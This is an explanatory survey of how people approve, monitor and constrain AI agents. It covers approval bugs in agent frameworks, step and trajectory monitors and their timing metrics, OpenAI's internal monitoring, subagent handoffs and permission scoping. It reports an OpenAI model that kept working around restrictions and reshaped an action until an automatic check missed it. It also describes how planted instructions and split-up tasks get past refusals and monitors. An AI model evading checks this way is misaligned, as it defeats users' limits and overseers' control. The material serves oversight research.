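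The frameworks that run agents were less reliable. When a user approved two cancellations in one reply, Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one. This happened in all three tasks with all three models, but not when the approvals arrived separately. CrewAI, another framework, skipped 336 of 672 approved actions when resuming certain kinds of paused work, though it respected all 672 rejections.

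Acting on an approval that no longer holds is more serious than losing an approval, which is sometimes only a nuisance because the user can ask again. In one banking test, the user approved a transfer, then withdrew the approval and approved a different transfer. The framework, Agno, made the first transfer anyway in all four runs with each model. In another test, the user approved a transfer only if enough money would remain in reserve. A different payment then reduced the balance, and Agno still made the transfer. Approving a plan carries more of this risk than approving a command, because more can change between the decision and the action.

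Deng and colleagues also ran public workflows for n8n, a tool that connects online services. In 59 workflows, they could compare the results of choosing "Approve" and "Reject". Four carried out the action after a rejection. Three of these sent a customer a reply, queued a video or published a social media post without checking the user's answer. The fourth recorded the rejected item as approved. None of these figures estimates how common such failures are in general use, because the researchers chose workflows whose approval steps they could interpret and deliberately built difficult cases for the frameworks.

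Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the exact action under review and propose checking again if the action's details change. An equivalent safeguard is harder to build for a plan because its commands don't exist yet.

### Is a person in the loop enough?

Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, that a person in the loop can make an agent safe only if that person understands what the system can and can't do, sees enough of its work, has real control over it, and can step in before the damage is done. They observe that developers tend to provide ways to intervene and neglect the rest, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. The user then risks becoming a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

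The researchers' evidence comes largely from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. In one test, an agent had to compare how a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then combined them. Instead, it used one fly to represent the group, and by chance the answer fell within the accepted range. They found the mistake only when they read how the agent had reached its answer. The expected procedure was sound, so approving it beforehand would not have helped.

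The tester study supports part of this critique, since most of the 1,053 testers approved the dangerous command even though all of them could have refused it. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with watching agents at work. Ten of the 12 daily users interviewed often watched their agents to catch mistakes, but mostly found the records illegible.

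Fieldwork can show how oversight fails, but not how often. In the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues, people caught more than half of the unwanted actions when the prompts gave them enough information to judge, which is a reason not to dismiss human review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. A reviewer who sees a few such requests and expects them to be risky is in a very different position from a tester on the fiftieth routine prompt.

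Wang and colleagues defend human involvement for a different reason. They argue that some decisions depend on facts that only the user knows and that even a perfect model couldn't infer from the request. That is a good reason to consult the user, but it doesn't mean the user should approve every command. The user can instead state the limits of a request once. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, stating these limits made automatic reviewers far more accurate. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers' practices, likewise suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before starting, and that permissions should match the risk of each action.

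Users can state such limits when they review a plan, whether or not they are good at spotting danger. In the payments job, a user could read the plan and add that agents must leave existing databases alone, even though the plan doesn't mention deleting one. An automatic reviewer could then apply that limit to every later command, as long as the limit is also passed to whatever reviews the testing subagent.

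## What does reviewing an agent's whole trajectory add?

A reviewer can check every command against the user's limits and still miss what a series of commands is leading to. OpenAI ran into this problem in 2026 with an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models stopped and went back to the user when a restriction blocked them, but the new model often kept trying, on one occasion for an hour, until it found a way around the restriction.

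In another incident, an automatic check blocked one of the model's actions, and the model changed the form of the action until the check no longer detected it. The model stated this purpose in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI paused access to the model and concluded that checks on single actions were no longer enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would not have approved.

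Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long jobs, and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. It also added a monitor that reads the trajectory as it grows and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's limit or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm.

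This monitor judges the combined effect of the calls and acts on the whole session, whereas auto mode's reviewer reads earlier calls only to judge the next one.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations from internal use in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. It published no figures, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The severity ratings also seem to depend partly on luck. One missed command would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop, and did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed, but it would probably learn of any circumvention mainly through the same monitor.

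### Judging steps and judging trajectories

A model that is good at judging complete trajectories may be bad at judging the next step. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same set of models on both skills, using three benchmarks of complete trajectories and two of single steps. In the single-step benchmarks, the model sees the record so far and a proposed tool call.

They report F1, a score that combines two quantities. Precision ($P$) is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe. Recall ($R$) is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags, or one minus the false negative rate. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high:

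$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 depends heavily on how common unsafe items are. The gate in the earlier example blocks 8 of 10 dangerous calls and 99 of 990 harmless ones. Its recall is 80% but its precision is only 7.5%, so its F1 is about 14%. If half of the calls were dangerous and the gate's error rates stayed the same, its F1 would be about 84%. The scores below are therefore useful for comparing guards on the same benchmark, but they don't predict how often an alarm would be right in ordinary use.

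| Model | What it learned to judge | Trajectory F1 | Step F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | nothing specific (a general model) | 63.3 | 69.2 |
| AgentDoG | whole trajectories | 77.8 | 61.1 |
| TS-Guard | single steps | 58.4 | 79.9 |
| StepGuard | both | 83.3 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | nothing specific (a general model) | 84.4 | 83.3 |

The AgentDoG in this comparison is Qwen3-4B further trained on whole trajectories, which raised its trajectory score by 14.5 points and lowered its step score by 8.1. TS-Guard shows the opposite pattern, although it is a larger model and its developers also built the two step benchmarks.

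Reviewing a whole trajectory and checking a single step take different skills, partly because they answer different questions. *AgentDoG* (2026) defines its task as deciding whether an agent behaved unsafely at any point in a trajectory. Suppose the release notes in the payments job contain a planted instruction, and the agent ignores it and runs the tests. A step guard should allow the test command, but a guard trained to search a whole record for danger may find the planted text and flag the command that follows. A complete trajectory also shows what each action led to, while a step guard has to decide before the action runs.

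AgentDoG's errors fit this explanation. In a separate analysis of its judgements, it recognised 98.8% of unsafe actions but only 26.5% of safe ones, so it would block most ordinary work if used as a gate. The base model had the opposite fault, recognising 98.9% of safe actions but only 22.2% of unsafe ones.

StepGuard also starts from Qwen3-4B, but its training examples isolate the agent's choice at the risky step. An automatic generator writes a trajectory in which one action is the first unsafe one, then keeps everything before that action and writes two other continuations. In one, the agent refuses to take the risky step. In the other, it notices the risk and finishes the task another way. The earlier record is identical in all three, so the guard can't use it to tell them apart. The generator also writes a harmless trajectory that uses the same tools, so that the guard doesn't learn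 to treat the tools themselves as dangerous.

After learning from 3,000 such examples, the guard still blocked too many safe actions. To correct this, the researchers used reinforcement learning that gave more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the guard was judging less accurately. Compared with the same training without it, the reweighting raised accuracy on safe actions from 75.3% to 78.4% and lowered accuracy on unsafe ones from 88.3% to 86.4%.

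StepGuard's results show that one small model can learn both skills, and GPT-5.4 does well at both without special training. The conflict in AgentDoG's scores therefore comes from how it was trained, not from the two tasks themselves. StepGuard has some advantage on ATBench, one of the trajectory benchmarks, because its generator borrows that benchmark's tools and risk types. On R-Judge, another trajectory benchmark, AgentDoG scored slightly higher than StepGuard (90.0 against 89.6).

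Zheng and colleagues also used StepGuard to guard a working agent that ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They tested it on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks in which tool results contain planted instructions. Attacks succeeded in 1.2% of cases on AgentDojo and 9.3% on AgentDyn. The average attack success rate was 77.3% lower than with no guard, and the agent completed only 2.8 percentage points fewer of its ordinary tasks.

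The guard reduced completion of harmless tasks much more on AgentHarm, where the harmful request comes from the user. Completion fell from 70.9% to 52.8%, while the score for harmful behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4. No other guard tested had a clearly better balance between the two. None of these tests covered long jobs, several agents, or attackers who adapt to the guard.

### How soon after the first wrong step?

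A guard gets the same F1 score whether it flags a trajectory before or after the damage. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures timing separately. Models wrote its trajectories, which are coding jobs based on 127 incident patterns, and people with security backgrounds marked the first step where the agent goes beyond its task. The trajectories average about 13 steps.

If $s_r$ is the first wrong step, $s_d$ is the step at which a monitor first raises an alarm, and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{det}}$ is the set of bad trajectories that the monitor flags at all, then the early intervention rate is

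$$\mathrm{EIR}_k = \frac{|\{T \in \mathcal{R}_{\text{det}} : s_r \le s_d \le s_r + k\}|}{|\mathcal{R}_{\text{det}}|}$$

The researchers set $k$ to 3. If an agent first goes wrong at step 10, an alarm at any step from 10 to 13 counts as timely. An alarm at step 9 doesn't count, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet. The rate ignores trajectories that the monitor misses completely, so the last column of the table multiplies it by recall to give the share of all bad trajectories caught in time.

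| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Early intervention rate | Bad trajectories caught in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | 20% |
| 23 categories of fixed constraints | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | 2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini judging each step in context | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | 85% |
| Text patterns, with the model for unclear cases | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | 30% |

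These results come from 108 bad trajectories and 108 clean ones from the same tasks. The text patterns caught most of the bad trajectories, but their timing score was no better than the 0.24 expected from an alarm at a random step. On average, they raised the alarm five steps too early, on harmless code that happened to match a pattern. The combined system inherited this problem because it used the model only for cases that the patterns could not classify with high confidence.

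Felicia and colleagues tested patterns that were general security rules, unrelated to the task. Their evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuitable for supervising agents in real time. In the tests of *ActPlane*, text patterns that researchers wrote for individual project policies did almost as well as a language model that judged each tool call.

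The choice of $k$ is also lenient for irreversible actions, because an alarm one step after the old test database is deleted would count as early. This matters little for GPT-4.1-mini's score, since its median delay was zero steps and the monitors judged each action before it ran. The model did worse when the violation was gradual or hard to see. Its early intervention rate was 1.00 for destructive actions, but 0.78 for data leaks and 0.72 for agents that gave themselves extra permissions, with about 18 trajectories in each category.

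### The harm window

Some harms have no single wrong step. A user can divide a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, and the agent may do several harmful things before it completes the project. Pramod and colleagues handle this by marking an interval in each harmful trajectory, which they call the harm window:

$$W(\tau) = [E(\tau),\, O_{\text{exec}}(\tau)]$$

$E$ is the first message in which the agent commits to doing anything harmful. $O_{\text{exec}}$ is the tool call that carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls between them, inclusive.

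One of their examples is a trajectory of 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71, in which a user gets an agent to steal a company's financial data:

- At message 14, the agent writes a deceptive email to the company's staff. The draft harms nobody until the agent sends it, so the window hasn't opened.
- At message 25, the agent announces that it will send the email. This is $E$.
- Over the next messages, it collects passwords from the replies, and at message 51 it logs in as an employee.
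- At message 67, it announces that it will send the data it has found to the attacker.
- At message 68, it does so. This is $O_{\text{exec}}$.

The window is therefore $[25, 68]$, which is 44 messages wide. An alarm at message 14 is early, and one at message 71 is late. An alarm at message 67 gets the same full credit as one at message 25. It would prevent the theft of the financial data, but the attacker would already have the passwords.

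Most windows are much narrower. The median is 10 messages when a user splits up the harmful request. When the agent follows a planted instruction, the median is 2, one message to announce the action and one to take it. The deletion in the payments job would probably look like the second kind, so a monitor would have to judge nearly every message to have a chance of stopping it.

The start of a window is partly a matter of opinion. Claude Opus 5 chose $E$ for the split-up requests without seeing the overall goal. When GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 40 of the same trajectories, it picked the same message in 27. Most of their disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all.

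### What seventeen monitors caught

Pramod and colleagues ran 17 monitor configurations on a benchmark of about 6,200 trajectories. In 1,164 of them, the user splits up a harmful request, and half of these also include unrelated harmless requests. In another 1,881, the agent obeys a planted instruction. The rest are harmless or end with the agent refusing. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote nearly all of the agents' messages and simulated tool results.

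The researchers set each monitor's alarm threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of harmless trajectories. The table shows four monitors, all running on Gemma 4.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split requests: caught | Split requests: caught in window | Planted instructions: caught | Planted instructions: caught in window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The current message | the agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
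| Everything so far | the agent's action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Everything so far | the intent behind the tasks | 95.6% | 16.6% | – | – |
| Quotes picked from everything so far | how suspicious the agent is | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The first two rows show most clearly what the longer record adds, because those monitors differ only in what they see. The monitor with the earlier record missed 5.7% of the split-up requests, compared with 21.6% for the monitor without it, and it missed almost none of the planted instructions. Pramod and colleagues make the same argument for a wider view when a user spreads the pieces of a request over several agents.

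The monitor in the third row has no result for planted instructions because it couldn't keep false alarms under 10%, and its lowest rate at any threshold was 63%. In that part of the benchmark, the harmless trajectories also contain a planted instruction, which the agent refuses to follow. A monitor that judges the intent behind everything in the record reacts to the planted text whether or not the agent follows it. A similar problem may explain why AgentDoG blocks too many safe steps.

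Even the best monitors raised their first alarm inside the window for only about half of the split-up requests. The researchers also chose the alarm threshold using the same trajectories they scored, which favoured the monitors. When they set the threshold in advance on separate trajectories, that share fell by about 12 percentage points on average for the monitors on Gemma 4.

Nearly all of the badly timed alarms were too early. The researchers read 21 of them and found that they often flagged preparation, such as writing the deceptive email. Only one came before anything harmful appeared in the record. Allowing alarms up to four messages before the window raised the share by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they examined. Many of these alarms would have stopped the harm, so the low scores in the table understate how useful the monitors could be.

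An early alarm can be unnecessary, because the agent might have refused by itself. To measure this, the researchers copied 548 harmful trajectories up to some point and added a refusal. With most of the models tested, monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the copies in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Stopping these sessions would prevent no harm, although a deployer might still want to know that somebody had made the requests.

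### Review during a session and after it

The monitor that OpenAI added for its long-running model reviews a session while the agent is still working. Review can also happen after a session ends, or during it without the power to stop it. A reviewer with the finished record can see the results of every action and notice what the agent never did, and the agent doesn't have to wait for the review. But a review after the session can't undo permanent damage.

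As of March 2026, OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents was closer to the second kind. A monitor running on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. It had access to everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning, and people looked at the more serious cases within 30 minutes. That is soon enough to stop an agent that works for days, but too late to prevent damage done in a few minutes.

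The monitor mostly found agents that were too eager to get round restrictions to finish the user's task. OpenAI had found no sabotage or scheming. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent could share its blind spots or even cover for it. OpenAI reduces this risk by having several monitors read each trajectory, some running on older models.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automatic layers in the system as of October 2026: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation. Activation probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal signals instead of its text. People respond to what the layers find, and the stated aim is to let them intervene before an incident escalates. OpenAI evaluates the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic.

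Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that outside testers with deep access to the system as it stood in July 2026 found several new weaknesses.

Review of a finished session can tolerate more false alarms than monitoring of a live one. If a monitor pauses a session by mistake, the agent stops and the user has to work out why. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less. A false alarm about a finished session takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't delay the work, so an overseer can set a lower threshold for flagging finished sessions and catch more problems.

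### How a longer record can mislead

The tests by Feng and colleagues showed that models can overlook important details far back in a long record. The last monitor in the table above is designed to address this with two model calls. The first picks at least five quotes from the record that bear on how suspicious the agent is, and the second sees only those quotes and the user's first message. This monitor caught about as much overall as the one that judged the agent's action from the full record. It timed its alarms slightly better for split-up requests but slightly worse for planted instructions. Much of a long record can apparently be left out with little loss, provided the model picks the right quotes.

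Extra history may not help a reviewer who judges each step separately. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several pull requests. Monitors that were only given more history missed it. The monitor that caught it kept a running record of suspicious signs.

A longer record also contains more text that somebody else wrote, including the agent's own explanations, which Anthropic removes from its reviewer's view. Removing them can hide evidence of the agent's purpose. In OpenAI's incidents, the clearest evidence that the model was deliberately getting round a check was in its comments and reasoning, where it wrote that it was doing so. A reviewer that saw only the tool calls would have had to infer this from a series of odd steps.

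Which policy is better probably depends on the threat. An agent that is overeager but open about it reveals this in its prose, while one that is following a planted instruction or hiding its aims may write prose that reassures the reviewer. Reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than earlier models, and expects that similar declines in monitorability in later models would soon make it much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

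A monitor can read a longer record without raising the alarm later. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, the monitor that read everything so far timed its alarms better than the one that read only the current message. Alarms are delayed when a monitor judges less often or waits for enough suspicious steps to accumulate. In the payments job, a monitor that reads the orchestrator's trajectory after every message could raise an alarm as soon as the orchestrator writes the order to delete the database.

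## What is lost when one agent hands work to another?

A monitor that reads only the testing subagent's history is less able to tell what the user wanted than one that reads the orchestrator's. The subagent's history begins with the orchestrator's instructions, and a monitor that sees nothing else will mistake them for the user's wishes.

### An order in the user's place

The user's intent disappears in four ordinary steps:

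1. The user asks for an upgrade of the payments library and a pull request.
2. The orchestrator writes a message for the testing subagent. It asks for a test run with the new version, and adds that the subagent should first delete the database `payments_test_old`.
3. The harness starts the subagent with that message in the position where a conversation normally has the user's first message.
4. The subagent issues the command to delete the database, and a reviewer compares the command with the subagent's history.

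Auto mode's rule against deleting a resource the user never named would block this command in the orchestrator's conversation but not in the subagent's, where the first message names the database. Anthropic acknowledges that "tasks look fully authorized" from inside a subagent. The reviewer can apply the rule correctly and still allow the deletion, because the orchestrator's words appear in the record as the user's.

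A user's limits can disappear in the same way. If a user writes "don't push" during a session, auto mode's reviewer blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. The reviewer finds such limits by rereading the conversation, because they aren't stored as rules. A subagent normally starts without that conversation, so the limit may be lost unless the orchestrator repeats it. A limit in the project's instruction file is safer, because the reviewer reads that file and most subagents load it. A deny rule is safer still, because it blocks matching commands in every agent, although it matches only the text of the command.

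The handoff also hides where an order came from. The orchestrator may have decided on the deletion on its own, misread the request, or copied the idea from a planted instruction in the release notes. The subagent receives the same sentence in each case. Auto mode's probe for planted instructions scans tool outputs, but by this point the order is in the orchestrator's message instead.

Claude Code labels text more carefully when a subagent reports to the orchestrator than when the orchestrator delegates to a subagent. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the report arrives under a header that marks it as subagent output, with a note that any instructions or claims of approval in it carry no authority from the user. The harness also inserts a backslash into text that imitates its own messages, so that the orchestrator doesn't mistake that text for part of the conversation.

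A subagent, by contrast, treats messages from the agent that started it as normal instructions. But no agent's message can count as the user's answer to a pending permission prompt or change a subagent's permission settings. These limits don't protect the old database in auto mode, where the reviewer may see no reason to block the deletion and no prompt appears.

One remedy is to give the subagent the whole conversation. Claude Code calls such a subagent a fork, and by default the orchestrator can start one without being asked. A fork's history contains the user's request, so the fork should be able to recognize the added order as the orchestrator's idea. But a subagent sometimes needs to work independently of the earlier conversation. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) lists delegation among the product's main risks, because a carelessly created subagent can inherit the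 conversation it was supposed to audit. An agent that checks code edits may be more useful if it hasn't read the editing agent's reasons for them.

These two needs conflict only if the reviewer has to read the same history as the subagent. A harness could show the reviewer the user's original request and give the subagent only the orchestrator's message.

### Auto mode's checks at the handoff

Anthropic instead has the reviewer judge the work at both ends of the handoff, as well as during it.

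| When the reviewer judges | What it judges | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the subagent starts | the task description | refuse, so that the subagent never starts |
| While the subagent works | each action, under the same rules as in the main conversation | block that action |
| When the subagent finishes | all its actions and its final report | add a warning to the report |

The outbound check is meant to catch orders that the user never gave. When the orchestrator delegates the testing, the reviewer still has the user's messages and can recognise the deletion as the agent's own choice. An earlier approval doesn't let the orchestrator skip this check, because auto mode suspends any rule that lets subagents start without review. The reviewer also reads messages that agents send each other during the work, including follow-up orders, but by default its rules allow messages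 between agents working together in one session.

The return check is meant to catch a subagent that had harmless instructions and then went wrong. Suppose the orchestrator asks only for a test run, but a log file contains a planted instruction and the subagent obeys it. Nothing in the task description could have revealed this. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer reads its full history of actions before the orchestrator sees the report. If the reviewer finds a problem, the harness still delivers the report, with a security warning at the top. If the reviewer is unavailable, the report arrives with a note to verify the work.

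The warning is useful if the subagent's report is itself dangerous, for example because it contains an instruction to publish a password. It comes too late to undo anything the subagent has already done, such as deleting a database or sending data to an outside server. Another problem is that the warning goes to the agent that started the subagent. If that agent ordered the deletion, it may see no reason to act.

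The outbound check and the check on each action can each catch some problems the other misses. Suppose the orchestrator writes "reset the test environment, then run the tests". The outbound check would probably allow this because it looks harmless. If the subagent then decides to delete the old database as part of the reset, auto mode's rule should block the command because nobody has named that database. If the orchestrator had explicitly ordered the deletion, the outbound check would be more likely to catch it, but the later check would be less likely to, because the order named the database.

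The worst case is therefore an explicit order that the outbound check wrongly allows. In most of its known misses on single actions, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's consent as covering it. It might make the same mistake here, accepting "upgrade the library and get the tests passing" as permission to clear out old databases. The order would then look like the user's explicit instruction in every later check.

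Such a miss is more serious when subagents are nested. Anthropic runs the same checks when a subagent starts its own subagent. If the testing subagent passes on the deletion order, the reviewer at that second handoff compares it with a history in which the orchestrator already takes the user's place. The error rates Anthropic published at launch cover tool calls in general and don't list handoff checks separately, so there is no public estimate of how often an unwanted order gets through.

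### Do agents refuse less when a task arrives in pieces?

Like the reviewer, the model that runs the subagent can be a safeguard, because it may refuse a dangerous task. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still refuse when an orchestrator divides the work.

The OS-Blind benchmark tests computer-use agents, which read screenshots and operate a desktop with mouse and keyboard. Its 300 hand-written tasks all have harmless user instructions. In 159 of them, the danger is in the environment, such as a phishing page or a deceptive pop-up. In the other 141, ordinary work leads to harm, such as sending someone outside the company a document that contains passwords. Each system tried each task three times, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent did the harmful thing at least once.

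| System | Dangerous environment | Harm through ordinary work | All tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 82.4% | 62.4% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5 as orchestrator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as operator | 93.1% | 92.2% | 92.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles | 93.1% | 87.9% | 90.7% |

The last two rows used CoAct-1, a framework in which an orchestrator writes subtasks and an operator carries them out on the screen. The last row is the fairer comparison with the first because both use the same model. But the single agent had at most 15 steps per task, while CoAct-1 allowed five subtasks of up to five steps each. Some of the extra harm may come from having more steps to finish the task.

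A second experiment removes most of that difficulty. Ding and colleagues picked 43 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had always refused at the first step when working alone, but that CoAct-1 had never refused. They gave the single agent these tasks again in three forms:

| What the agent received | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| The user's original instruction | 27.9% |
| All the orchestrator's subtasks, joined together | 79.1% |
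| A single instruction that the model had reconstructed from the subtasks | 86.1% |

The first figure is above zero because the model's refusals vary from one attempt to the next. In one task, an email asked the user to run an attached script. The model recognised the email as phishing and refused to download the script when given the original instruction, but it downloaded and ran the script when given the subtasks.

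Ding and colleagues attribute this to a loss of intent. The subtasks leave out what the user was trying to achieve, so the model doesn't recognise the danger. The third row counts against a rival explanation, that a list of precise commands puts a model in the habit of carrying out orders. The reconstructed instruction was a single high-level request like the original, and the model still didn't refuse. Something in the user's own wording had mattered, and the model couldn't recover it even from the full set of subtasks and the first screenshot.

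The gap of about 50 percentage points doesn't apply to tasks in general, because the researchers chose the 43 tasks for this contrast. The models are also more than a year old. The comparison across all 300 tasks better indicates the usual effect, even though its step limits were unequal.

The size of the subtasks also affected how often the orchestrator refused. In another test, on 80 tasks, the researchers kept the total at 20 steps and varied how many steps each subtask could take. The orchestrator refused five tasks when each subtask could take two steps, and 15 when a single subtask could take all 20. To write the longer subtask, it had to spell out a whole plan, such as logging in to a bank and transferring money, while a short one might only ask the operator to type a username. At every size, the operator refused only one or two tasks, and most of the 80 went ahead without a refusal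 from either agent.

In OS-Blind, the subtasks omit context that would have revealed a danger, whereas in the payments job the orchestrator adds an order of its own. For both problems, the result with reconstructed instructions suggests that it is better for a reviewer to have the original request than to infer what the user wanted from all the subtasks, which is unreliable, at least with a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

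### What frameworks check and pass on

OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two ways to involve a second agent when using the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents. A developer can let a specialist take over the conversation, or a manager agent can keep control of the reply and call the specialist as a tool. OpenAI uses "handoff" only for the first, a narrower sense than the one used so far. The developer's choice affects how much the second agent knows.

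| Arrangement | What the second agent starts with | What the first agent gets back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents SDK, handoff | the whole conversation, unless a filter changes it | nothing, because the specialist takes over |
| Agents SDK, agent as a tool | the input that the manager supplies | the specialist's result |
| Claude Code, ordinary subagent | the orchestrator's message, usually with the project's instruction file | the final report |
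| Claude Code, fork | the whole conversation | the final result |

In the first arrangement, the specialist and anyone who reviews its work can still read the user's request. OpenAI's *Handoffs* also describes a ready-made filter that removes all tool calls from the history, so the specialist can read what the user asked for but not what earlier agents did.

The SDK's automatic checks, which OpenAI calls guardrails, don't cover every agent. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* distinguishes three kinds. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. If three agents work in sequence, the middle one has neither. Tool guardrails are attached to particular tools and run every time an agent calls one of those tools.

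If a developer built the payments job with a manager agent and specialist agents, both agent-level guardrails would apply to the manager. The input guardrail would check a harmless request for an upgrade, and the output guardrail would check the final summary, which may not mention the database. OpenAI warns against relying on these guardrails alone in such a workflow and recommends putting a check next to the tool that causes the side effect.

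A check on the database tool would at least run before the deletion. The developer could require human approval for that tool, and the whole run would pause even if the call came from an agent several layers down. But a check that reads only the tool's arguments could identify the database without establishing whether the user asked to delete it. Applications built with the SDK don't automatically get Codex's Auto-review, so developers have to supply their own way of judging that.

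For security testing, OpenAI recommends comparing every sensitive call with a written scope that lists the approved targets and actions. The scope doesn't pass through the orchestrator, so none of it is lost at the handoff. This only works if someone has written a scope, which is normal in security work but rare for requests such as a library upgrade.

### Which permissions a subagent inherits

In OpenAI's Codex, subagents inherit the current sandbox policy, and new subagents also inherit any settings the user has changed during the session. When a subagent needs approval, the request appears in the user's main view, labeled with its source, and the user can open that agent's thread before deciding. If nobody is there to answer, the action fails and the orchestrator receives the error.

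Claude Code's subagents normally inherit the main conversation's permission mode. A subagent's configuration file can't override that mode if the main conversation is in auto mode, accepts file edits automatically, or has permission checks switched off. Under manual approval, the file can select another mode, including one that accepts file edits without asking, but it can't switch off permission checks completely.

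A subagent can also have abilities that the orchestrator lacks. Anthropic lets users connect a subagent to outside services that are unavailable in the main conversation, partly so that the descriptions of those services don't take up space there. The orchestrator can query such a service only through the subagent.

A permission granted to a subagent can also extend to the agent that called it. Suppose a background subagent running tests asks to run a command, and the user grants permission for the rest of the session. Claude Code applies that permission to the whole session, including the main conversation, though the user may have been thinking only of the subagent's tests.

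An agent could bypass inheritance by opening a shell and launching another agent with weaker restrictions. Auto mode's rules block this by default.

An orchestrator in Claude Code can't check a subagent's actions from the final report alone, but the harness saves each subagent's full record in a separate file and keeps it for 30 days by default. An overseer has to open those files and link them to the main conversation to see what happened.

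### The confused deputy

An agent that acts for someone with fewer permissions than its own raises an old security problem. Norman Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident with a compiler on a shared computer. Users could tell the compiler where to write its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system folder, because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder contained the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

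The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system correctly confirmed that the compiler could write to that folder. The compiler held permissions from both its administrators and its user, but it had no way to specify which it was relying on when it opened the file. Hardy proposed sending the permission with the request. Instead of supplying only a file's name, the user would hand over the right to write to that file, which they could do only if they had that right themselves.

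The testing subagent could become this kind of deputy. It needs permission to create and delete databases, because the test suite does both. Whoever wrote the planted instruction in the release notes has no access to the test server. If the orchestrator copies the instruction into the subagent's task, the subagent uses its own permission to carry it out. A Claude Code subagent with connections that the orchestrator lacks can be misused in the same way.

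Security designers conclude from such cases that a delegate should never receive more rights than its delegator holds. Under this rule, the user can give the orchestrator only rights the user has, and the orchestrator can pass on some or all of those rights, but no others.

### Permissions that can only shrink

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) turns this rule into a gate for systems with several agents. The gate sits outside the models, and every tool call passes through it. At the start of a session, the gate receives a signed record of what the user has delegated. An agent can't alter this record, however persuasive the text it writes.

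The record describes a scope $S = (R, A, D, X)$. $R$ is the set of resources that an agent may use, $A$ the types of action it may take, $D$ the classes of data it may touch, and $X$ the pairs of actions that it may not combine. When one agent starts another, the gate combines the first agent's scope with the scope that the second agent's role allows:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{parent}} \cap R_{\text{role}} \qquad X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{parent}} \cup X_{\text{role}}$$

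$A$ and $D$ narrow in the same way as $R$. The new agent gets only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, and it must obey the prohibitions from both. Suppose the orchestrator may use the code repository and the test server, and the testing role normally covers the test server and a staging server. The testing subagent gets only the test server. The orchestrator can't pass on access to the staging server because it has none.

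The gate also keeps budgets for things such as irreversible actions, computing cost and the number of agent layers. An agent starts with its parent's usage already counted against its budgets, so delegation doesn't reset them.

Muruaga proves two results about this design. The first concerns the blast radius, the set of resources that an agent could still affect within its scope and remaining budget. If $BR_{\max}(p_i)$ is the blast radius of the $i$th agent in a chain, then

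$$BR_{\max}(p_i) \subseteq BR_{\max}(p_{i-1})$$

An attacker who takes over a subagent therefore can't reach anything that its parent couldn't. But the guarantee allows a subagent to have the same access as its parent, so it limits the damage only as much as their roles restrict access. It also covers only one chain of agents at a time. If three subagents each start with the orchestrator's remaining budget, and the gate doesn't pool their spending, together they could exceed that budget.

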